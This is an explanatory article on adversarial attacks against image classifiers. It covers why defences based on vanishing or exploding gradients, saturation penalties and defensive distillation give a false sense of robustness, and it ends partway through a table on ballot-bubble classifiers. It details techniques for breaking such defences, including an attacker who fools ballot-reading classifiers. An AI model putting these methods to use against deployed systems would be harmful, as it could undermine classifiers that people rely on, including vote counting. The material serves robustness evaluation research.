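# Exploding and vanishing gradients as a defence against adversarial attacks, and why the defence fails

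## How attacks use gradients, and what it means for a gradient to vanish or explode

An adversarial attack makes a neural network misclassify an input by changing that input only slightly. Many attacks on image classifiers compute how fast the network's error would grow or shrink if each pixel became a little brighter, then change every pixel in the direction that increases the error. The list of these rates of change is called a gradient. Some defences, by design or by accident, make the gradient useless to the attack. The gradient may vanish, meaning it shrinks to nothing, or explode, meaning it becomes so large, or changes so quickly between nearby inputs, that it misleads the attack. The attack then stalls and the network looks robust, but the slightly changed inputs that it misclassifies usually still exist, and an attacker can find them by other methods.

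### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit. Suppose it correctly puts an image x in class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for x as a valid image z that lies within a distance ε of x and that the classifier puts in a class other than c. The meaning of ε, the perturbation budget, depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common ℓ∞ budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every pixel value at once by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

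This definition does not include a method for finding z, so such a point can exist even if no attack finds it.

Researchers also state what the attacker knows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its weights and the full defence, except for the outcome of any random choices at test time. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) study a much weaker, black-box attacker, who can only send inputs to a remote model and see which label it returns. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that white-box attacks are more powerful but black-box attacks are more realistic, since companies that sell access to a model rarely let anyone inspect its internals.

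### Two attacks and a steep sigmoid

The standard white-box attacks start from the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x with true label y. Usually it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input, and the result, ∇ₓL, is the input gradient. (The vanishing and exploding gradients familiar from deep-learning courses are weight gradients, and a problem for training.)

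Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Close to x, the loss is roughly linear, so a change η raises it by about η · ∇ₓL. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the loss grows most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own derivative's sign. This raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. That sum has one term per pixel, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, that comes to 19.6.

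On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9% with ε = 0.25. A maxout network, a more complicated nonlinear model, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The smallest classifier that shows how such an attack can fail has a single number x as its input:

f(x) = sigmoid(1000(x − 0.3)), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

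Here f(x) is the probability of class 1, so the classifier chooses class 1 above x = 0.3 and class 0 below it. The attacker starts at x = 0, whose true class is 0, and has a budget of 0.5, so any point from −0.5 to 0.5 is allowed. The points above 0.3, which make up a fifth of this interval, are all adversarial examples.

The slope of f at 0 is about 1000 · e^(−300), or 5 × 10^(−128). FGSM uses the slope of the cross-entropy loss for class 0, which is 1000 · f(x) and at x = 0 is almost exactly the same number. This slope is tiny but positive, so its sign is +1. In exact arithmetic, the attack therefore succeeds, because the FGSM step lands on x′ = 0.5, where f is almost exactly 1.

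On a computer, FGSM may fail because of rounding. Most deep-learning software works by default in single precision, a 32-bit format with no positive number smaller than about 10^(−45), which stores this slope as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM adds nothing to x and returns the point it started from. Rounding is the only cause of the failure here, because f is a logistic regression, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that for logistic regression FGSM gives exactly the most damaging change within the budget. Switching to 64-bit numbers, which extend below 10^(−300), would make the attack work on this f, but not if the 1000 in f were replaced by 10,000. The slope at 0 would then be 10,000 · e^(−3000), which 64-bit arithmetic also rounds to zero.

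FGSM trades strength for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y)) )

α is the step size, and Π projects any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed point. Attackers usually start at a random point within the budget and run the whole procedure several times.

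Suppose a run on the steep sigmoid begins at x = 0.25 with α = 0.1. The slope of the loss there is about 2 × 10^(−19), which single precision can hold. Its sign is +1, so PGD moves the full 0.1 to x = 0.35, crossing the boundary in one step. Further steps take it to 0.45 and then to 0.55, which the projection pulls back to 0.5. If a run begins below about 0.2, the gradient is exactly zero and the run never moves. Seven in ten random starts fall in that region, so a single run will probably fail, but the chance that ten runs all fail is less than 3%.

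The size of the gradient therefore mostly doesn't matter, because the attacker uses only its sign. If the attacker stepped by α times the raw gradient instead, a slope of 10^(−19) would effectively stop the attack. (Under an ℓ2 budget, attackers commonly divide the gradient by its own length, with much the same effect.) A tiny gradient stops an attack of this kind if the computer rounds it to zero or if its direction is lost. The direction can be lost even when the gradient is not rounded to zero. Each entry of the input gradient is a sum of many terms, and when those terms nearly cancel, the rounding error can exceed what is left, making the sign random. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the failures of PGD on the cross-entropy loss to these two numerical causes, underflow and rounding, and find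 that the gap between the two largest logits strongly affects the error.

Gradients also vanish in real networks, where random restarts do not always help the attacker as they do in one dimension. Croce and Hein examined a network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of its input gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, restored nonzero entries and made PGD far more effective. The network's robust accuracy, meaning the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack, was 78.94% against PGD on the cross-entropy, with five restarts and at every step size they tried. With the same weights and budget, it was about 40% against PGD on a loss built directly from differences of logits. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an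 upper bound on true robustness, and the cross-entropy attack gave a bound nearly 39 percentage points looser.

### Why a long product shrinks or grows

A deep network applies one layer after another. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector, and passes every entry through a nonlinear function φ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the last layer's output with respect to the input is a product with one pair of factors per layer, which *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018) writes as

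J = (D^L W^L)(D^(L−1) W^(L−1)) ⋯ (D^1 W^1)

where L here counts the layers and each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of φ at that layer. The input gradient is the transpose of J times the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output.

In the simplest case, each layer contributes one number to the product instead of a matrix. The slope of the ordinary sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so with weights of 1, the product over seventy-five layers is at most 4^(−75), which is below the smallest positive number in single precision. If each layer multiplies by 4 instead, the product after sixty-four layers is above the largest. Matrices behave similarly. *Random orthogonal additive filters* (2022) explains that the norm of their product typically approaches zero or infinity as the depth grows. This doesn't happen in every network, and *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix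 in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes networks whose J grows or decays exponentially with depth from stable ones, in which J depends less strongly on depth. Whether the gradient of a deep network vanishes or explodes depends on the typical factor by which its layers multiply it.

A single bad factor can also make a gradient vanish or explode. The steep sigmoid has one layer, and its gradient is the weight, 1000, times the sigmoid's slope, which depends on x. At x = 0 the slope is about e^(−300), so the gradient is almost zero despite the large weight. At the class boundary, x = 0.3, the slope is 1/4 and the gradient is 250. The same function therefore has a vanishing gradient at one point and a very large one a short distance away.

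Neither slope predicts f far from the point where it was calculated. From x = 0, the straight-line approximation predicts that f at 0.5 will still be about 10^(−128), when it is really 1. From x = 0.3, it predicts that f will pass 1 after a further 0.002 and reach 50.5 at x = 0.5, which is impossible for a probability. A large gradient is therefore unhelpful even when the computer stores it accurately, because it describes f only very close to the point. In one dimension its sign is still right, but in an image with thousands of pixels, on a surface that bends sharply everywhere, the signs at one point may be wrong for much of the next step. A gradient can also overflow. Athalye and colleagues encountered this in a defence that randomly drops neurons, where the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero and the gradient blew up until they repaired the computation.

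### Failing to find an adversarial example

An evaluator who ran only the single-precision FGSM attack, which started at 0 and stayed there, would record the input as robust within a budget of 0.5. But evaluating f at −0.5, −0.4 and so on up to 0.5 takes eleven calls and finds two clear misclassifications, so the input is not robust. Any search that covers the interval will find the boundary.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model. When PGD succeeds with a change of 0.35, it proves that 0.35 is enough, though the true minimum is 0.3. Security requires a lower bound, a size below which no change fools the model, and a failed attack doesn't provide one. Mądry and colleagues require the same guarantee when they define robustness by the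 highest loss over all allowed changes, because if that maximum is small, no allowed attack can succeed.

The missing bound depends on the largest slope in the region, so a small derivative at the starting point does not supply it. To get from f(0) ≈ 0 to f = 0.5 within a distance of 0.5, the function must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere on the way. The input would therefore be safe if one could show that the slope stays below 1 over the whole allowed interval. Here the largest slope is 250, which guarantees safety only out to 0.5/250 = 0.002.

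Checking a handful of other points isn't conclusive either. Slopes above 1 occur only within about 0.007 of the boundary, which is 1.4% of the interval. If an evaluator measures the slope at a hundred random points, there is a one-in-four chance that every measurement is below 1. Goodfellow made essentially this objection to CLEVER, a method that estimates a network's robustness from gradients at randomly sampled points. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary vulnerable network, which rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The network works as before, apart from the loss of precision. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network gets a very high robustness score.

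Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to treat PGD's failure to find an adversarial example as evidence of robustness. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this and similar runs they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture is reasonable for the networks they studied, and PGD is still the usual first test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used and powerful attack of its type. But the conjecture only covers attacks that rely on gradients. If the gradients are broken, all of these attacks can fail together, so their failure is no evidence that the input is safe.

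### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that build a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by copying the label of the closest training example. It has no useful gradient, yet it often fails on adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of itself. Goodfellow's later definition lists the ways a gradient can be useless. It can be too small, point the wrong way, be too noisy, or belong to a surface so unevenly curved that following the gradient makes no progress. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree but makes the same criticism, that these defences exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

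Training can produce masking unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for cases in which the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, and they describe three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence is numerically unstable or contains a step with no derivative, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input, so that the gradient from one random draw misrepresents the average. Exploding and vanishing gradients typically come from defences that evaluate a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. Such a loop is equivalent to an extremely deep network, so its gradient contains a long product of derivatives.

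The boundaries between these terms are loose. A gradient that underflows to zero has vanished in the ordinary sense, but it could also be called shattered because the cause is numerical instability. If a network saturates during training without being designed to, its gradients are masked but not obfuscated.

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's own paper had set for the attacker. They could not lower the claimed robustness of the other two, which both train the network on adversarial examples. The seven cover all three kinds of obfuscation, and only two, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, belong to the exploding and vanishing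 kind. Defense-GAN was the one broken only partly. The results are therefore strong evidence about obfuscated gradients in general but weaker evidence about exploding and vanishing gradients in particular.

Attackers have three ways round a useless gradient, and all of them work on the steep sigmoid.

An attacker can repair the gradient. Dividing the quantity inside the sigmoid by 1000 leaves the class boundary at 0.3 but changes the slope at x = 0 from 10^(−128) to about 0.24. FGSM on the repaired function steps to 0.5, which the original f misclassifies. The repair is harder for more complicated defences, but the attacker still differentiates a better-behaved function in place of the defended model.

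Attackers can query the model with different inputs and compare the outputs, as in the eleven-point search above. The steps between inputs must be large enough to change the output. In single precision, f(0.001) and f(0) are both zero, so comparing inputs that close together gives an attacker no more information than the derivative did.

An attacker can also transfer an attack from another model. Suppose the attacker trains a classifier on the same task and gets sigmoid(5(x − 0.35)), a gentler curve with its boundary slightly misplaced. Its slope at 0 is about 0.6. FGSM on this substitute moves the input from 0 to 0.5, which the steep original also misclassifies, because both boundaries lie between 0 and 0.5. Papernot and colleagues relied on the same resemblance between decision boundaries to attack models whose internals they could not see. They argued that a defender may withhold the directions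 in which a model is sensitive, but an attacker can discover them by other means.

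## Saturated networks and defensive distillation

The steep sigmoid, whose class boundary lies at 0.3, has almost no gradient at x = 0 because it is saturated there, meaning that its output barely responds to a change in x. Units inside a deep network can saturate too. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum h of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function φ to it, and the unit is saturated when φ is flat at h. A sigmoid is nearly flat when h is far from zero, where its output is close to 0 or 1. A ReLU, which outputs max(0, h), is flat for every negative h. The slope of φ at each unit is a factor in the chain-rule product, so if enough units saturate, hardly any gradient reaches the input. The softmax at the end of the network can also saturate, when one logit is much larger than the rest.

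### Training hidden units to saturate

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on long sums of inputs, in which tiny changes add up. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, observed that nerve cells mostly avoid such long sums. Electrical currents in a neuron's branches work like switches, which limits the number of inputs that add up linearly to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Nayebi and Ganguli trained artificial networks into a similar switch-like state, without using any adversarial examples, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

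λ Σ_l Σ_i φ_c(h_i^l)

Here h_i^l is the weighted sum at unit i of layer l, φ_c measures how far that sum is from the nearest flat part of φ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a ReLU, φ_c(h) is max(0, h), so the penalty pushes the sums below zero. A sigmoid is never exactly flat, so Nayebi and Ganguli used its slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), instead. This links the penalty directly to vanishing gradients, because the slopes it adds up are the diagonal entries of the matrices D in the chain-rule product for the input gradient, and training pushes them towards zero. Nayebi and Ganguli wanted the network's output to be insensitive to its input, and they chose this penalty partly because it takes much less computation than the full matrix of derivatives.

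They found it essential to start λ at zero and raise it gradually during training, a procedure called annealing. For a network of fully connected sigmoid layers, λ rose to 1.74 in steps of 0.001. For a similar ReLU network, it rose only to about 4 × 10^(−8), in steps of 10^(−10). For a convolutional network, the standard design for images, λ ended at 10^(−5), and a working schedule was easier to find.

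The table gives their MNIST results. Each cell lists accuracy on unaltered test digits, then accuracy on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.41% | 99.35% / 5.62% |
| On FGSM examples | 92.27% / 81.71% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 99.32% / 83.83% |
| With the saturation penalty | 97.01% / 94.43% | 95.24% / 94.59% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

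The saturated convolutional network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy under FGSM attack. It did far better than the network trained on FGSM examples.

Nayebi and Ganguli also blended an image of one digit gradually into an image of another and measured how fast the output probabilities changed. The probabilities changed fairly smoothly in an ordinary network, but in a saturated network they stayed flat over long stretches and then switched sharply from one class to the other. At the switch, the saturated network was sensitive to only one direction in the input space, while the ordinary network was sensitive to several. They argued that the flat stretches would leave a gradient-based attacker without guidance, and that the single sensitive direction would leave few ways to change the output.

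They also compared hidden-layer activity for a hundred images of each digit. Images of the same digit formed tight clusters in both kinds of network, but the clusters were much further apart in the saturated one, and the separation grew from layer to layer. An attacker would presumably need a larger change to move an image from one cluster to another.

Their remaining argument concerned the weights. In saturated networks the distribution of weights had heavy tails, with most weights near zero and a few very large, as in the brain. To see why this might help, take a linear classifier whose two classes have orthogonal prototype vectors w₁ and w₂, and give it w₁ itself as the input. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the result only with a budget above

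ε_min = ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

where the ℓ1 norm in the denominator adds up the absolute values of all entries. A vector of Euclidean length 1 with n equal entries has an ℓ1 norm of √n, but a vector of the same length with a single nonzero entry has an ℓ1 norm of 1. Concentrating the weight in a few entries therefore raises ε_min. With random vectors of 20,000 entries, heavy tails raised this threshold, relative to the typical size of an input entry, by almost 40% over a normal distribution.

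Finally, they tried stronger attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong class. L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates curvature, fooled the ordinary network on every image they tried, usually within one or two iterations. It still failed on the saturated sigmoid network in most cases after a thousand iterations. Adam, another standard optimiser, ran for 30 million iterations without getting the saturated network to classify a particular image of a 3 as a 7.

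The first two of these arguments do not establish robustness. The steep sigmoid is also flat almost everywhere, with one sharp switch, and its robustness depends on how far away the switch is rather than how flat the curve is before it. Distance between clusters in a hidden layer also doesn't imply distance between images, since the steep sigmoid maps the nearby inputs 0.29 and 0.31 to almost 0 and almost 1. The argument about weights is better because it gives an exact threshold and doesn't depend on what an attacker can compute, but it covers only linear classifiers. The attacks all followed the gradient of the same loss, so a fault in that gradient could have stopped them all.

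### Lowering the gain

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, looked for such a fault. They trained three-layer sigmoid and ReLU networks with the same penalty and first confirmed the apparent robustness. The saturated sigmoid network correctly classified 97.2% of clean digits and 96.6% of FGSM examples. They then inspected the gradients and found that more than 98% of the entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

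A single sigmoid unit shows how such zeros can arise. Software usually computes the slope from the unit's output, as σ(1 − σ). At an input of h = 20, the output is about 1 − 2 × 10^(−9), which single precision rounds to 1, so the computed slope is zero, even though single precision could easily store the true slope of about 2 × 10^(−9). Halving the gain, which means multiplying h by 0.5 before it enters the sigmoid, lowers the output only to 0.99995 but raises the slope to about 5 × 10^(−5), which the software can compute.

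Brendel and Bethge repaired the gradient by lowering the gain of the sigmoids in a copy of the network. They ran FGSM on the copy and gave the resulting images to the original, fully saturated network, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network they found that the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the output layer instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. When they varied the gain of the sigmoid network over a wide range, the attack's success closely followed the share of nonzero gradient entries and was highest for gains below 10^(−3).

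The unmodified networks misclassified these images, so the images are real adversarial examples. The rebuilt networks also had heavy-tailed weights like those that Nayebi and Ganguli described, and the sigmoid network's units had activations at the same extremes. Neither property is therefore enough to make a network robust.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code, so they could not exclude unintended differences between their networks and Nayebi and Ganguli's. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. They report no test of a convolutional network, the type with the best score. They also did not repeat the targeted attacks, whose loss still has a gradient when the softmax saturates, although that gradient vanishes through saturated hidden units. In the 30-million-step run with Adam, the image moved steadily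 away from its starting point, so its gradient was not always zero. Steps in directions set by rounding error could produce this drift, but this is a guess. The comment is strong evidence that the saturation penalty alone does not make a network robust, but weaker evidence about the networks that Nayebi and Ganguli trained.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and three co-authors proposed a defence that saturates the softmax. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit before taking exponentials:

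p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1. To apply defensive distillation, one trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives to each training image. These "soft" labels hold more information than the original ones. For example, the label for an image of a digit might give 80% to 7 and 20% to 1. One then trains a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, at the same high temperature, and deploys it at T = 1. The method is adapted from distillation, which is normally used to compress a large network into a small one. The defenders hoped that training on soft labels would make the second network's output smoother.

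Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, report that FGSM with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST digits without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at temperature T = 100. For the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels completely instead of all of them slightly, the success rate fell from 97% to 0.45%.

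Much of the saturation comes from returning to T = 1 after training. During training the softmax takes z/T as its input, so the network has to produce logits about T times larger to reach the same confidence. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, these large logits enter the softmax undivided. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the absolute values of the logits on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

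### How rounding removes the gradient

Suppose there are two classes, and the logit of the true class exceeds the other by a margin m. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−m)), and the probability of the wrong class is

q = e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

The derivative of the loss is −q with respect to the true logit and +q with respect to the wrong one. At m = 5, q is about 0.0067, which is small but usable. Distillation at T = 100 increases a margin of 5 to about 500, which makes q about e^(−500), or 7 × 10^(−218), too small to represent in single precision.

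The derivative for the true logit reaches 0 at a much smaller margin than 500. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain that standard software obtains this derivative by computing the true class's probability, 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and subtracting 1. Single precision is much coarser near 1 than near 0, so above a margin of about 16.6, adding e^(−m) to 1 has no effect. The probability then comes out as exactly 1 and the derivative as exactly 0. The derivative for the wrong class lasts longer because the software keeps e^(−m) as a separate numerator, which is lost only when e^(−m) itself underflows. This happens near m = 104 if the hardware uses the very small "subnormal" numbers at the bottom of the format, and near 88, the figure Barron and colleagues give, if it doesn't.

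Between these limits, the gradient is nonzero but can point the wrong way. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1. The margin between them grows by 2, so the attacker should darken the pixel. If rounding removes the true logit's contribution to the gradient, only the wrong logit's +1 is left, and the attack brightens the pixel instead.

The thresholds depend on the number format. In double precision, the true logit's derivative rounds to zero above a margin of 36.7. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for running large models, it rounds to zero above 5.5, where the network is only 99.6% confident, so an attacker who computes gradients in that format can run into the problem on ordinary networks. Barron and colleagues remove this error by computing the true logit's derivative as minus the sum of the others, which avoids adding anything to 1. They developed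 the fix for training and did not test it on attacks. It should give attackers a correct gradient until e^(−m) underflows, so it can't help with a margin of 500 in single precision.

Dividing the logits by T helps because it brings the margin of 500 back to 5 and q back to 0.0067. A similar division helped with the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein examined.

### A small change to an old attack

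Carlini and Wagner applied this division to JSMA. The original attack estimates how much changing each pair of pixels would raise the target class and all the other classes combined. It sets the most promising pair to fully on or fully off and repeats, stopping after 112 pixels. It normally differentiates the logits, whose gradients do not vanish, but it still fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the attack treating a change in any logit as equally important. Moving a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 makes no practical difference, whereas moving the leading class from 10 to 0 makes a large one. Distillation magnifies the irrelevant changes along with the logits. The defenders told Carlini and Wagner that they had tested a version that differentiates the softmax output, which weights the classes properly but has a vanishing gradient.

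The modified attack differentiates the softmax output after dividing the logits by T, which avoids both problems. It also chooses one pixel at a time, using the difference between the two effects instead of their product. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this selects the pixel that most increases the target's probability. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the original attack, and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed slightly more pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

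*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a longer paper by the same two researchers, reports that FGSM still fails on distilled networks after the attacker divides the logits by T, which they could not explain. Brendel and Bethge's FGSM attack on the saturated ReLU network did succeed after a very similar rescaling. Some of distillation's effect on FGSM may therefore have a cause other than rounding.

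### Losses computed on logits

An attacker who leaves out the softmax doesn't need to know the temperature. The longer paper compares seven losses and settles on one that uses only logits. For a target class t,

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The attack searches for a small change that brings f down to zero or below, which happens when the target's logit is at least as large as every other. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by κ. The loss contains no exponentials, so multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies its gradient by 100.

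Using a logit loss does more than avoid underflow. Along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit changes roughly linearly, but its probability follows a steep S-shaped curve. In experiments on ordinary networks, the average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was 2^(−20) near the original image and 2^(−1) near the adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. The attack minimises the size of the change to the image plus a constant c times the loss, and no single c works well at both ends of that range. In one set of tests on undefended networks, attacks using a loss built from the target's probability found adversarial examples for 55% of randomly chosen targets, while attacks using the logit loss succeeded for every target.

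The logit attack also succeeded on every image it tried against networks distilled at T = 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and whether it limited the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean size of the change or the largest change to a pixel. The paper says that distillation added almost no value. For MNIST this seems right: the average ℓ2 change that the attack needed for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2. For CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a larger relative increase than the paper's wording suggests, though still a small change to a photograph. The temperature itself made no difference. In the defenders' tests, raising T from 1 to 100 had cut the success of JSMA on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. Across the same range, the average change that the logit attack needed had a correlation of only −0.05 with T. (Examples made on a substitute model also fool distilled networks, and so does the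 Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions.)

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that would not depend on the scale of the logits at all. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss for an image with true class y is

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

where π1 and π3 are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. If the network's logits are 10, 5 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/8. If distillation multiplies them to 1000, 500 and 200, the loss is still −5/8. Adding a constant to every logit makes no difference either. Croce and Hein point out that the loss therefore depends on the logits in the same way as the network's decision, which neither rescaling nor shifting can change. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the image is misclassified.

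The targeted version of the loss, for a chosen class t, changes the numerator to z_y − z_t and the denominator to z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2. With the old denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever t ranked third, so the loss would stay at −1 and have no gradient.

Yu and colleagues object that losses of this kind ignore all but two or three of the logits, which may weaken the attack. They keep the cross-entropy and rescale the logits separately for each image, dividing by the gap Δ between the two largest and multiplying by a constant t. They treat Δ as a constant when differentiating. This corrects the scale of the logits, as dividing by the distillation temperature does, but the attacker computes the right scale from the logits themselves. An earlier version of the method set t = 1 because this worked well in experiments. Yu and colleagues now derive t from a bound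 on the relative rounding error. The error is smallest when c(1 − p) is largest, where c = t/Δ is the scale factor and p is the probability of the top class after rescaling. This product becomes small if t is too large, because 1 − p vanishes, or if t is too small, because c vanishes. For two classes, c(1 − p) equals (t/Δ)/(1 + e^t), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28, close to the earlier value of 1. They report that the new loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the logit loss, DLR and their own earlier version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

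All these losses fix the gradient only at the last step of the network. When the hidden units are saturated, as in the sigmoid networks that Brendel and Bethge rebuilt, the zeros arise in earlier layers, and the gradient of a logit loss is still multiplied by them. The attacker then has to change the slope of the hidden units.

### A revised distillation

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) agree that the original method destroyed the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the model's error. Their revised version uses T = 1 throughout instead of a high temperature, and bases its soft labels on the first network's uncertainty. To measure this uncertainty, they run each training image through the first network twenty times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, and record how much the logits vary. The second network has an extra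 "outlier" class. The more the logits vary for an image, the more of its label goes to the outlier class and the less to the correct one. The training loss also includes a term that depends on the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one.

On MNIST, the revised network classified 97.28% of clean digits correctly, against 98.41% for an undefended network. FGSM, JSMA and a Carlini–Wagner-style optimisation attack each fooled the undefended network more than 90% of the time. The revised network corrected a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA examples with an ℓ2 change below 4 or flagged them as outliers, but the optimisation attack still succeeded at certain settings.

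To check for masking, Papernot and McDaniel built adversarial examples on other networks with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not, and tested them on the revised network. If its gradients had been misleading, these examples should have fooled it much more often than direct attacks did, but the rates were similar. This is better evidence than they had offered for the original defence, and they claim only that the revised one is less likely to suffer from masking. They call the evaluation preliminary because it covers one easy dataset. The direct attacks were also existing ones, not designed around the outlier class.

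### The same rounding without a defence

Networks can reach extreme logits without any defence if the task is easy enough. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They consider an attacker who prints ballots with bubbles that look empty but which the classifier classifies as marked. They tested common architectures, not those of any real vote-counting machine.

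Most of these classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles, and often completely confident. For a ResNet-20 trained only on such bubbles, the input gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero on all 1,000 images tested. Mahmood and colleagues worked through one case by hand, a grey test patch that the network classified as a mark. Its logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, which is far beyond the point where the true class's probability rounds to 1. The wrong class's probability, about 3 × 10^(−43), is so small that only a subnormal number could represent it, and in their calculation it came out as zero. The whole gradient at the softmax was therefore zero, and so was every gradient backpropagated from it, including the input gradient. A similar patch with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a nonzero gradient.

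The standard DLR loss needs at least three logits, but a two-class network has only two, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator and kept the difference between the two logits. This makes the loss an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's. The loss now depends on the scale of the logits, but that hardly matters to an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient. They ran both losses with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-20 when trained only on clear bubbles and when trained on ambiguous marks as well.

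| Budget (ℓ∞) | Clear bubbles, cross-entropy | Clear bubbles, logit difference | With ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | With ambiguous marks, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
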